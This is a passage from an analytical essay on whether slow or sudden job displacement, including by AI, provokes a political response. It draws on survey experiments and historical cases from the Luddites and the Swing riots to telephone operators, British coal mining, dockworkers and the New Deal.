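The extra risk of a fast decline would therefore do little by itself to make workers organise. But real layoffs may affect people much more than a figure on a screen, because workers see colleagues leave and can talk to one another about it. The survey also included only people who had a job, or who had worked before and were looking for one. It therefore left out young people who have never been hired, who are many of those who lose out on the slow path.

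The kind of evidence people see may influence which policies they prefer. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxes on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh showed participants a probability of losing their job, and these participants became more supportive of redistribution. Perhaps the videos made people think about AI while the probabilities made them think about losing income, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

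Support for social policy can also grow without fear of job loss. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age British participants try generative AI. Those who tried it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, but they also showed greater support for progressive social policy. If this result holds more widely, everyday use of AI might increase public support for protection even while displacement is too slow to frighten anyone.

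Better information might also reduce demand for a political response. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to total employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market, and this group's concerns fell. How people reacted to the information depended on what they had believed beforehand.

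Arntz and colleagues found that some people's fears went beyond what the research supported, whereas pessimists often assume that people underestimate slow displacement and that better information would alarm them. Reassurance based on that research would be misleading if AI later displaced far more workers than earlier machines had. Leicht warns of a similar danger, a misleading early phase.

### Blame and fairness

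Job losses can also lead people to demand a policy that does not match the cause. In a 2020 study, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had Americans read about layoffs and varied the stated cause. The causes included new technology, falling demand, bad management and moving production abroad. Participants could then favour no government action, financial help for the workers, or restrictions on imports.

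Most of the stories sharply increased support for government action, especially import restrictions. The story about production moving abroad had the strongest effect, particularly if the work went to a developing country. Reading that technology had caused the layoffs also increased support for import restrictions, even though these would not stop a machine from doing the work. Only the story about bad management raised support for financial help. A sudden loss of jobs to AI might therefore produce a strong political response without giving displaced workers the policy they need.

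Job losses from technology also seem to provoke a weaker political response than losses from trade. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, which found that support for candidates who promised to protect workers rose less in response to automation and AI than to shocks such as offshoring. If so, the cause of a job loss could matter more than its pace, and even a sudden wave of AI layoffs might win these candidates less support than a factory moving abroad.

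*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people who saw AI as a threat tended to favour policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Such a delay could turn a sudden displacement into a gradual one. By the pessimists' reasoning, the delay might then weaken the movement that achieved it. The optimists would see the extra time as a benefit in itself.

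People's sense of fairness may also affect whether they resist automation. For *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a firm introducing new computer technology. One group read only about lost jobs and lower wages. A second read in general terms that the technology would eliminate some jobs, create others and possibly lower prices. A third saw four tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

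People who read about both costs and benefits judged the firm's decision fairer than people who read only about costs. Among those who read about both, people given a general description judged the decision fairer than people given figures. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people without figures may have imagined larger benefits. Support for policies such as a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation did not differ between the groups, and all three groups preferred retraining.

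In the tables, prices mattered most. When the product became 20 to 50 percent cheaper, people were much more likely to consider automation fair. They also reacted to the number of jobs and to wage cuts, but not to wage increases. This result makes it easier to believe Boin and colleagues' point that a society may choose to live with a creeping crisis. If AI made services noticeably cheaper, many people might knowingly accept job losses.

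Other experiments have found conflicting effects on people's views of fairness. Magistro and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which one group read a politicised message about an automation shock and another read nothing about automation. The message made people more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which raised their support for redistribution. In a 2022 experiment by Ladreit, information about an automation shock instead made people more likely to think firms were justified in automating, and did not change their preferences on redistribution.

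The political language in Jeffrey's message may explain some of the difference. If it does, people need someone to present job losses as an injustice before they demand redistribution. A union or party could do this during a slow decline as well as after a mass layoff, though a layoff gives it a clearer example.

### Noticing change in small steps

Experiments outside the labour market have tested more directly whether people overlook slow change. In 2009 the psychologists Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory studies in which participants monitored other people's honesty. In one task, participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins. They were less likely to object when the estimates became dishonest gradually than when they did so suddenly. Gino and Bazerman attributed at least part of the effect to participants not noticing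 the change.

This is close to what the shifting baseline predicts, because people compared each estimate with the last one rather than with an honest starting point. But the finding needs independent confirmation before it can support much. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct.

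Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over well to job losses. The watchdogs had no colleague to remind them of the earlier estimates and no published record to consult. Workers have unions and newspapers, which can use official statistics to compare this year's employment with the level ten years ago. On the other hand, the experiment lasted minutes, while an occupation may decline over decades, which gives people far more time to forget.

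A 2025 study of climate data suggests that presentation can partly overcome the problem. In experiments with 799 people, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and two colleagues showed the same warming trend either as a continuous measure, such as average winter temperature, or as a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake had frozen each year. People who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. The average person in that group gave a higher rating than about 66 percent of those who saw the continuous data.

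Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to an illusion of a sudden shift. A temperature line rises gradually amid a lot of variation, whereas a lake that used to freeze almost every winter and now rarely does seems to have changed at a particular moment. The experiment shows that people react more to a slow change when it looks abrupt. It doesn't show whether they react less to slow change than to fast change, because the warming was equally fast in both cases.

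The unemployment rate resembles the temperature line. A labour-market equivalent of the frozen lake would be a yearly record of whether each large accounting firm in a city had hired any graduates. Nine firms out of ten might have hired graduates in the first year, but only two out of ten fifteen years later. A statistical agency could publish this record without waiting for a mass layoff, and it would show losses that the unemployment rate misses. But Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought a change was, and the petition experiment found that people can become more concerned without becoming more willing to act.

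### A direct test of pace

None of these experiments on automation held the total number of lost jobs fixed while varying only how quickly they disappeared. A direct test would also have to separate the speed of the losses from their form, because slow losses usually happen through unfilled vacancies and fast ones through layoffs.

Researchers could assign each participant to read about one of four declines in an occupation, which differ in speed and in whether employers lay people off. Suppose the occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 8,000 leave each year, and it loses 6,000 jobs in total. Employers could cut those jobs in one year or over six. At either speed, they could leave posts unfilled or lay people off, for example by dismissing workers in one town while still hiring in another.

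| | Layoffs | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6,000 people dismissed | 6,000 fewer people hired |
| Six years | 1,000 people dismissed each year | 1,000 fewer people hired each year |

If people reacted more to the one-year decline than to the slower one, whether jobs were lost through layoffs or unfilled posts, pace itself would matter. If they reacted equally to both speeds but more to layoffs than to unfilled posts, slow displacement would escape attention because it usually happens through unfilled posts. A law requiring companies to report hiring freezes might then help more than any change in pace.

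Participants would also have to receive the news in instalments. A person who reads that an occupation will lose 6,000 jobs over six years sees the total immediately, which prevents the baseline from shifting. Researchers could question the same people once a month for six months, with each month standing for a year. One group would read about 6,000 losses in the first month and none afterwards, while another would read about 1,000 every month. The second group would never become very concerned if people judged each month only against the previous one, but its concern would catch up with the first group's by the sixth month if they remembered the starting point.

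A third group could receive the same monthly news with a running total. If this group reacted more strongly than the group without the total, forgetting would be part of the problem and better statistics would help. If both groups stayed equally unconcerned, people would probably have noticed the decline and decided it did not warrant a response.

Researchers should measure an action that takes effort or money, because people say they will act much more often than they do. Counting real petition signatures would require a very large sample. If 3 percent of people sign after one kind of news and 4 percent after another, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would be more practical to measure how much of their survey payment people donate to a campaign for displaced workers. Researchers could record each donation within the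 survey and link it to the news that the donor had read.

An experiment on separate individuals still could not show whether they would organise. A group experiment could test this by letting ten players earn wages for a simple task and then lose them, either all in the same round or one player at a time. In each round, any player could pay towards a campaign that would compensate everyone who had lost their wages if at least five players paid. Players who all lost their wages together would share an interest in paying, but if they lost them one at a time, the campaign could succeed in the early rounds only if players who still had their wages paid to help those who did not.

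## Historical cases of displacement by machines

In six historical cases from Britain and the United States, job losses took anywhere from weeks to decades. The cases also differ in how close together the workers lived, whether they had a union, what they blamed for the losses, and how the wider economy was doing.

### Handloom weavers and machine breakers

In late eighteenth-century Britain, machines took over spinning, yarn became cheap, and more people wove it by hand. Factories then adopted the power loom, which took work away from the hand weavers. The MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts that the economist David Ricardo believed machines were bound to help workers until he saw weavers' wages collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the largest sectors of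 the British economy.

Hundreds of thousands of people kept weaving by hand while their wages fell by more than half, according to Diplomatic Courier. They stayed in the trade because power looms needed few workers, other industries offered few well-paid jobs before the railways of the 1830s, and independent weavers disliked factory discipline. Most therefore lost their living through falling pay rather than mass dismissal.

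Weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, and in 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to create one. A select committee heard their evidence in 1834 and 1835 and favoured local boards to set wages, but the Commons refused these too. A royal commission then studied the trade for several years and concluded in 1841 that the government could do little. The weavers' slow decline brought almost no relief, which matches the pessimists' claim that slow losses escape a political response. But lack of attention does not explain this outcome, because Parliament knew about the weavers for more than thirty years. Few weavers could vote, and most members of Parliament thought the state should not set wages.

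Other textile workers got a much quicker but hostile response. Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites smashed machines in the Midlands and the north of England. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

The Luddites' attacks were sudden, but the displacement behind them was mostly gradual, so they do not make a clear contrast with the weavers. The knitters of Nottinghamshire worked on a kind of frame already more than two centuries old, and they objected mainly to employers who used it to make shoddy goods for low pay. The cloth finishers of Yorkshire did face machines that replaced them, but these had been spreading for years. Both groups were living through a wartime slump in trade and high food prices. Their attacks drew the attention of the government at once,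 and the government, which did not depend on their votes, used force against them.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In 1830 farm labourers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, which Andrew Meikle had invented 44 years earlier. Threshing, the work of beating grain out of its husks, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, and farmers adopted them slowly until prices fell after 1810. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and women and boys could operate it.

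The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine breaking. Farmers and landowners received threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added reports from agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without one.

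This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil acquired more machines. Those parishes had been no more riotous than others before 1830, but they were afterwards. Using this method, Caprettini and Voth estimated that each additional machine led to about 6.4 more riots, while the simple comparison gave a figure below 0.4.

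These two estimates are so far apart that the share of the riots the machines caused is very uncertain. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. Multiplying the number of machines by the larger estimate gives 0.40 riots per parish, more than occurred, while the smaller estimate gives 0.024, or about 8 percent of the total. The larger estimate has a wide margin of error, and the smaller one is probably too low because the records miss most machines. Caprettini and Voth know of attacks on threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one.

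They report winter unemployment of 7.6 percent in areas with machines and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures are probably increases from summer to winter, because their summary statistics put the average winter rate at 12.8 percent and the average increase from summer at 5.5 points. On either reading, the machines made winter unemployment worse.

Caprettini and Voth describe the loss of threshing work as rapid, in contrast to the gradual decline of jobs for telephone operators and secretaries. But they also report that adoption of threshing machines had been accelerating for about twenty years before the riots. A labourer could lose his winter work in the season when a local farmer bought a machine, but the country lost this work over decades. Gradual displacement therefore did not prevent a mass uprising, though it may have postponed one.

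The pace of mechanisation does not explain why the riots came in 1830. The harvest had been poor, and in earlier decades landowners had enclosed common land where labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. "Someone's always going to throw a match", he said, so researchers have to explain why the forest was dry. Machines and riots were more strongly associated in parishes where landowners had enclosed more land. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work, the association was only a third as strong as in the other half.

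The labourers in the Swing riots of 1830 had no union to organise them. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that the riots spread outwards from Kent along the roads, as labourers heard that others nearby had already rebelled. This resembles threshold models of protest, in which people join once enough others have. It also supports Jedlička's view that a slow process can end in sudden unrest.

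### Who gained from the riots

The rioters frightened people who could vote. The 1831 election became a referendum on reforming Parliament, which the Whig party supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. By their most cautious estimate, the riots caused about half of the national increase, or roughly 7 points. In estimates based on each constituency's distance by road from the first riots, the riots would account for the whole increase.

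In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that the riots had less influence on politicians who already had seats. They compared how members voted in March 1831, before the election, when the Commons passed the reform bill at its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Rural riots near members' constituencies made no difference. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, and petitions and peaceful meetings had more. The two findings are compatible because local riots could change whom voters elected in the spring without changing the minds of members who had won their seats before the riots spread.

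The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to middle-class householders but not to farm labourers, increasing the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, although labourers relied on it in winter. The commitment argument explains why a frightened elite would share power, but this elite shared it with people who had not rioted. A sudden crisis can therefore force lasting political change that does little for the displaced workers who caused the alarm.

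The riots may have helped the labourers more directly, by delaying new technology when Parliament would never have done so. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, claimed that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where riots had taken place. But this claim does not appear in the main text of the published article, so it is weak evidence.

### Telephone exchanges, one city at a time

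American telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly in each city and gradually across the country. Until the late 1910s, operators at AT&T connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Over the next two decades, telephone companies installed mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves, in exchanges serving over half the country. In cities with up to 100,000 people, AT&T usually converted every telephone at once.

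In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the cities' different conversion dates to measure what happened to the operators. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent. Because many women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross tracked individual operators by matching census records with family trees from a genealogy website. They compared these operators with similar women in the same cities and with operators in cities that had not converted.

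Ten years later, women who had been operators before a conversion were less likely to have a job, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators in particular tended to leave the workforce. Younger women who reached working age after a conversion were as likely to find work as earlier generations had been. Many became secretaries or typists, often in industries that had not employed any before, and others took lower-paid jobs serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had to fall much for these younger women to find work.

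The count of lost jobs understated how many women the change affected. Operators made up only about 2 percent of working women aged 16 to 25, but few stayed long, so many more would have held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off operator work as a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected generations. Most of those women found other work, though it was not always as good.

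No major public programme for displaced operators followed, and they were in a weak position to demand one. They had won a strike in New England in 1919, but their union collapsed after a failed strike in 1923. Many were under 21 and could not vote. The conversions came one city at a time, so when one group of operators lost their jobs, most operators elsewhere still had theirs, much as in the sequencing model. The federal government later expanded social protection through the New Deal, but it did so in response to the Depression.

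Here too, a lack of attention does not seem to explain the lack of help. Feigenbaum and Gross write in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared that young women's opportunities had gone for good, and that this fear proved wrong. Optimists can count these later generations as a success, but the women who already worked at the switchboards suffered lasting losses and are a better example for pessimists. Each city's operators lost their jobs almost overnight and still got little help, so the case does not support the idea that sudden losses set off a political response.

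AT&T's conversions also did more harm where the rest of the economy was weak. Other employers were less able to hire young women in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had reduced demand. Threshing machines, a century before the telephone switches of the 1930s, had also done more harm where there were fewer other jobs.

### British coal before and after 1970

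British coal mining shed hundreds of thousands of workers in the 1960s without a national strike over closures, but in 1984 miners held a year-long national strike over them. The state had owned the mines since 1947 and ran them through the National Coal Board. *The Rise and Fall of the British Coal Industry*, in the student magazine The Manchester Historian, reports that more than 400,000 miners had to leave the industry.

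Machines were only one of the reasons. Oil was becoming cheaper, and World Socialist Movement's *The Decline of Coal*, a party journal's article from the late 1960s, reports that its share of the country's fuel rose from 15 percent in 1957 to over 37 percent in 1967. New laws against smoke, natural gas from the North Sea and nuclear power also reduced demand for coal. At the same time machines were cutting and loading more coal per miner. The two causes multiply each other. If demand cuts output by a third and machines raise output per miner by half, employment falls to

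(2/3) / 1.5 ≈ 0.44

of its earlier level. In this illustration, either cause on its own would have left two-thirds of the jobs, so it would be arbitrary to say that one of them destroyed the other 22 percent.

The government and the Coal Board did respond to the early closures. The government banned nearly all coal imports and taxed oil, but these measures had failed and 120,000 more miners were about to lose their jobs, according to Time's *Britain*, an article about the board's chairman, Alf Robens. In Scotland, ministers and industry brought alternative jobs to mining areas between 1958 and 1967 because the union pressed for them, according to *Deindustrialization and the Moral Economy of the Scottish Coalfields, 1947 to 1991* (Phillips, 2014). For example, after a fire closed the Michael colliery in Fife in 1967, the government refused to reopen it but changed its regional policy, and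 within a year a large whisky company had moved to the area.

This was a substantial response without a mass strike. Miners also had other reasons to stay at work. Swansea University's *Background* says the National Union of Mineworkers was pessimistic about stopping the closures and its leaders were reluctant to strike, especially while the Labour Party was in office. Ordinary members grew resentful as pits closed and their pay fell behind other workers', and some local branches campaigned on their own. The closures hit some regions much harder than others. *Fighting for the soul of coal* (2024) traces how opposition that began in mining communities grew into national protest and led to the strikes of 1972, 1974 and 1984.

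The British miners' strikes of 1972 and 1974 are hard to reconcile with the claim that workers lose leverage as their numbers fall. The industry had already lost hundreds of thousands of miners, yet both strikes won large pay rises, and the second led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election he lost. Power stations still depended on coal, so the remaining miners could cut off much of the country's electricity. Their leverage came from the disruption a strike could cause, which had little to do with how many of them were left.

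British miners had less leverage in 1984 than they'd had ten years earlier. On 6 March, according to Perchard and Phillips, the Coal Board showed the unions a forecast that it would lose more than £100 million in the coming year. Scottish pits produced about 5 percent of the coal but accounted for more than half of the expected loss, so they were obvious candidates for closure. Half of Scotland's miners were already in dispute with their managers, and by 12 March the strike had spread across Britain. But the government had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil in power stations. Most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the strike collapsed after a year.

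*Injustice, deindustrialisation and the 1984–1985 Miners' Strike in Scotland* (Phillips, 2023) contrasts the careful management of the 1960s and 1970s, which gave miners a say and protected their communities, with an abrupt change under Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s. Closures accelerated under her government, but the closures of the 1960s were more extensive overall. The larger losses therefore met less resistance and brought more help. The most obvious difference was the availability of other work. Unemployment was low for most of the 1960s, and a miner who lost his job in 1965 could often move to another pit or a new factory. In 1984, about 3 million people were unemployed.

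This comparison involves the same industry, union and electoral system, unlike comparisons between countries or centuries. It suggests that the treatment of displaced workers depended more on the government and the labour market than on the pace of job losses. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the 1984 strike began over the closure of pits that lost money.

### Dockworkers who sold their consent

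Longshoremen on the American West Coast negotiated over machines before most of the machines arrived. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the cargo in each load and set the number of men in each gang. By the late 1950s its leaders expected shipping companies to introduce equipment that would make these rules hard to defend. In 1957 they decided informally to let employers buy out the rules.

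The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended restrictions on load weights, repeated cargo handling and gang sizes. In exchange, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, longshoremen received benefits to protect them against the machines' effects on their work and job security. Employers paid into a fund for pensions and guaranteed earnings.

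The feared losses were slow to come. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million had built up in the fund by 1966. The union voted to pay $1,200 to each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen. A second agreement dropped the guarantee of pay for a 35-hour week and increased the lump sums. Members' support fell from two to one for the first agreement to seven to five for the second, according to Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of the union's leaders.

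In July 1971 West Coast dockworkers began a strike, mainly over mechanised freight handling, that closed the ports for 134 days. Workers' Liberty calls the strike a defeat and blames union leaders who told members that modernisation was inevitable. But eleven years after the first agreement on mechanisation, the dockworkers could still disrupt the economy enough that Congress passed an emergency law requiring arbitration.

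The 1960 agreement is good evidence against the idea that workers organise only after a shock. The longshoremen could foresee displacement, and they bargained while employers still needed their consent. The workers in the earlier strike example would have to do the same in year 0. But the longshoremen had unusual advantages, because ships could not easily avoid the coast's ports and a single union covered all of them. Office workers who have no union and compete with colleagues in other cities could not make the same bargain.

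The agreement also protected only part of the workforce. Full union members got job security, but casual labourers and a second category of workers, known as "B" men, did not, and many of them lost work. Future dockworkers were not represented in the negotiations. Because the bargain covered a single industry, it was not a coordinated political response. The case suggests that anticipating job losses can lead to protection for people who already hold jobs, but it provides no example of protection for people who would have been hired later.

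### The American automation scare

Automation became a national political issue in the United States in the mid-1960s, mostly because of predictions of job losses. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in this period. Computers were running assembly lines and performing secretarial tasks, and newspapers speculated that they would put millions out of work. Interest groups demanded government action but disagreed about what it should be.

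Congress passed the first major law, the Manpower Development and Training Act, in March 1962, before the panic over automation peaked. In May 1961, with unemployment at about 7 percent after a recession, President John F. Kennedy had proposed retraining several hundred thousand workers over four years. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes him as saying the aim was to replace skills that automation and industrial change had made obsolete. Elmer Holland's warning about workers whom nobody hires also dates from 1961.

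Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment had already fallen to about 5 percent. By the time the commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), unemployment was down to 3.8 percent. The commission blamed the earlier joblessness mainly on weak demand for goods and services, but it still recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families. Congress never adopted a general minimum income.

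This episode does not clearly support either side. Politicians paid attention to a slow and largely hypothetical loss, and passed a law within a year of Kennedy's proposal. That counts against the attention link, though the recession had probably helped. The more ambitious proposals arrived when unemployment was at its lowest in over a decade, and few voters had an urgent reason to support them. Their rejection is also hard to call a failure, because machines did not cause the mass unemployment people had feared. A retraining law may have been enough for the displacement that occurred.

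The 1960s scare shows how easily an early alarm can fade. The commission began its work during a panic, but the economy was booming by the time it finished. If machines had still been slowly displacing workers while unemployment fell, the commission's report would have reached a public that had just been reassured. Leicht fears the same sequence with AI.

### Comparing the cases

The textile and coal cases each contain two episodes, so the comparison has eight rows.

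| Episode | Pace | Concentration | Workers' organisation | What workers or the public blamed | Wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Mostly gradual | Textile districts | Secret local groups | Machines and employers who cut pay | Wartime slump |
| Handloom weavers, 1800s–1840s | Decades | Textile districts | Petition campaigns | Power looms and low pay | Growth with repeated slumps |
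| Farm labourers, to 1830 | Decades nationally, fast in a parish | Wheat-growing counties | None | Threshing machines and low pay | Poor harvests |
| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | Two decades nationally, overnight in a city | Spread across cities | Weak after 1923 | Dial telephones | Boom, then Depression |
| Coal miners, 1958–70 | Large losses over about a decade | Older coalfields worst hit | Strong union, cautious leaders | Oil, the Coal Board and the government | Low unemployment |
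| Coal miners, 1984–85 | Faster closures | Scotland especially vulnerable | Strong but divided union | Coal Board and government | High unemployment |
| Dockworkers, 1960 | Expected in advance | West Coast ports | Strong union | New cargo equipment | Growing trade |
| US automation debate, 1961–66 | Feared as sudden, gradual in practice | National | Strong unions in industry | Automation | Recovery, then boom |

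The responses do not line up with pace.

| Episode | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Troops and the death penalty | About a year from the first attacks |
| Handloom weavers | Inquiries and almost no relief | No relief 33 years after the first rejected bill |
| Farm labourers | Repression, then a Reform Act that excluded them | Riots 44 years after the invention, the Act two years later |
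| Telephone operators | No major programme | None came |
| Coal miners, 1958–70 | New local jobs, import limits and an oil tax | During the closures |
| Coal miners, 1984–85 | National strike, which failed | Six days after the Coal Board's forecast |
| Dockworkers | Payments in exchange for consent | Before most of the losses |
| US automation debate | Retraining law, then a commission | Ten months for the law, almost five years for the report |

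The handloom weavers and the telephone operators fit the pessimists' prediction about policy, because their jobs declined gradually nationally and they received little or no help, even though people noticed the decline. The Swing riots fit part of the prediction, since decades of mechanisation passed before a mass protest, but they also show that such a delay can end abruptly.

The dockworkers, the miners of the 1960s and the American retraining law fit the optimists' account better. In each case, workers or politicians used the time that a slow or expected loss gave them. The three most dramatic confrontations ended badly for the workers who started them. The Luddites and the farm labourers faced soldiers and executions, and the miners of 1984 lost their strike, after which their pits closed.

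These cases do not show that confrontation causes failure, because people are more likely to riot when they have no peaceful way to get what they want, and a government that refuses to negotiate is also more likely to repress them. The weavers petitioned for decades under the same political system that hanged Luddites, and did hardly any better. Peaceful methods worked for the dockworkers and the miners of the 1960s because employers or ministers had reasons to bargain with them.

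### What else could explain the differences

Whether workers could vote distinguishes those who received help from those who did not at least as well as the pace of their losses does. The British workers displaced before 1832 had little electoral power, and none received substantial help, whether their losses came quickly or slowly. Every group that received help could vote. But all of that help came after 1945, when governments had larger budgets, better statistics and a commitment to high employment. The vote may have mattered mainly because it produced such governments.

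Organisation also mattered, but it was not enough. Dockworkers won payments through a strong union, and the miners' union won new local jobs in the 1960s. The same union lost in 1984, when its members were divided and the government had prepared for a strike. Farm labourers staged the largest uprising of the six cases without a union, but had nobody who could negotiate a settlement.

A strong economy makes displacement less painful, which weakens protest, as it did near the manufacturing towns of 1830 and in the coalfields of the 1960s. But it also makes help cheaper, because a government can attract new employers to a mining town more easily when firms are expanding. Low unemployment therefore went with both less unrest and better treatment. Anyone who judged the political response by the number of riots and strikes would have wrongly concluded that the 1960s miners were ignored.

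Whether workers could tell what had displaced them seems to explain less about the political response than might be expected. Farm labourers, weavers and telephone operators could all see the machines that did their work, yet received little help. Having a clear cause to blame did give people a target, and many Swing rioters attacked threshing machines. In the American debate, people blamed automation for unemployment that owed more to weak demand, and this led to a useful retraining law. AI may be harder to see than a threshing machine, but these cases give no reason to think that visibility alone would protect workers.

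Eight episodes are too few to separate these influences. Even if pace, concentration, organisation, the vote and the state of the economy each took only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and most never occurred in these cases. For instance, none of the episodes involved a sudden and permanent loss among well-organised voters during a boom, which would show whether a shock helps workers who are otherwise in a strong position. The 1960s and 1984 coal episodes are the closest to a controlled comparison, but the government and the economy differed between them as well as the pace.

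### Cases that nobody remembers

These six cases are a biased sample. The Luddites, the Swing rioters and the miners became famous because they fought, and the dockworkers and the automation commission left documents because somebody responded. Caprettini and Voth observe that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare so far, so most declines probably left few records.

A made-up example shows how this distorts the comparison. Suppose 10 of 100 slow declines and 10 of 20 sudden ones led to protest, and historians remember nine-tenths of the cases with protest and one-tenth of those without.

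| | Actual cases | With protest | Remembered cases | Remembered with protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 100 | 10 (10%) | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Sudden loss | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Protest was five times as likely after a sudden loss as after a slow one, but among the remembered cases it looks less than twice as likely, because people have forgotten most of the slow declines that nobody resisted. This bias makes slow losses seem more likely to provoke a response than they are, so it favours the optimists. The Swing riots and the 1960s automation debate are therefore weaker evidence against the pessimists than they first appear.

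Writers can also introduce the opposite bias. A writer looking for an example of neglect will choose the handloom weavers, and may overlook an occupation that needed no response because its members retired or found better jobs as it shrank. A quiet decline can mean that workers suffered without help or that few suffered, and only records of what happened to them afterwards can show which.

Two of the studies reduce the problem by including places where nothing happened. Caprettini and Voth's data include the 86 percent of parishes that had no Swing riots, and Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that converted to dialling with many that did not. Each study still concerns a single famous technology. To compare technologies fairly, a researcher could pick at random from the occupations in an old census that later shrank, and search for petitions, strikes and laws connected with each. This would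 also count the occupations whose workers never got a political response. Edin and colleagues selected occupations by their later decline rather than their fame when they measured lost earnings in Sweden.

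## Sudden crises and the policies they set off

The most dramatic confrontations in the historical cases ended badly for the workers, but each involved a single industry. People who expect a sudden AI shock to force governments to act usually have larger crises in mind, such as the Great Depression, the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020. Machines did not cause these crises, but the crises show how the American government responds when millions of people lose their jobs within months or a few years.

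### The Depression and the New Deal

American share prices collapsed in October 1929. Unemployment rose from about 3 percent that year to about 25 percent in 1933, while output fell by more than a quarter. President Herbert Hoover relied mainly on employers, charities and local governments to help people through the slump. Congress raised tariffs in 1930 and taxes in 1932. It waited until July 1932, 33 months after the crash, to authorise $300 million in loans to the states for relief.

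Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 with large majorities in both houses of Congress. Within three months the federal government was making grants for relief and hiring young men for conservation work. The laws that outlasted the crisis took longer. The National Labor Relations Act, which protected the right to join a union and bargain, became law in July 1935. The Social Security Act, which created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, followed in August, almost six years after the 1929 crash.

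People organised during those years. In March 1930 hundreds of thousands joined demonstrations that the Communist Party had called for the unemployed. In 1932 about 20,000 First World War veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus, until the army drove them out. About 1.5 million workers went on strike in 1934, including the West Coast longshoremen whose union later bargained over machines. Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working, and his clubs attracted about two million members. Congress was receiving petitions for Townsend's plan while it debated Roosevelt's much smaller pensions.

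The New Deal is the best American example of a shock that led to lasting protection. It fits the earlier argument that a partial shock leaves workers with leverage. But when the Social Security Act passed in 1935, unemployment had been very high for about five years, so the depth and length of the crisis may have mattered more than how suddenly it began. The Act also excluded farm and domestic workers, and with them most Black workers.

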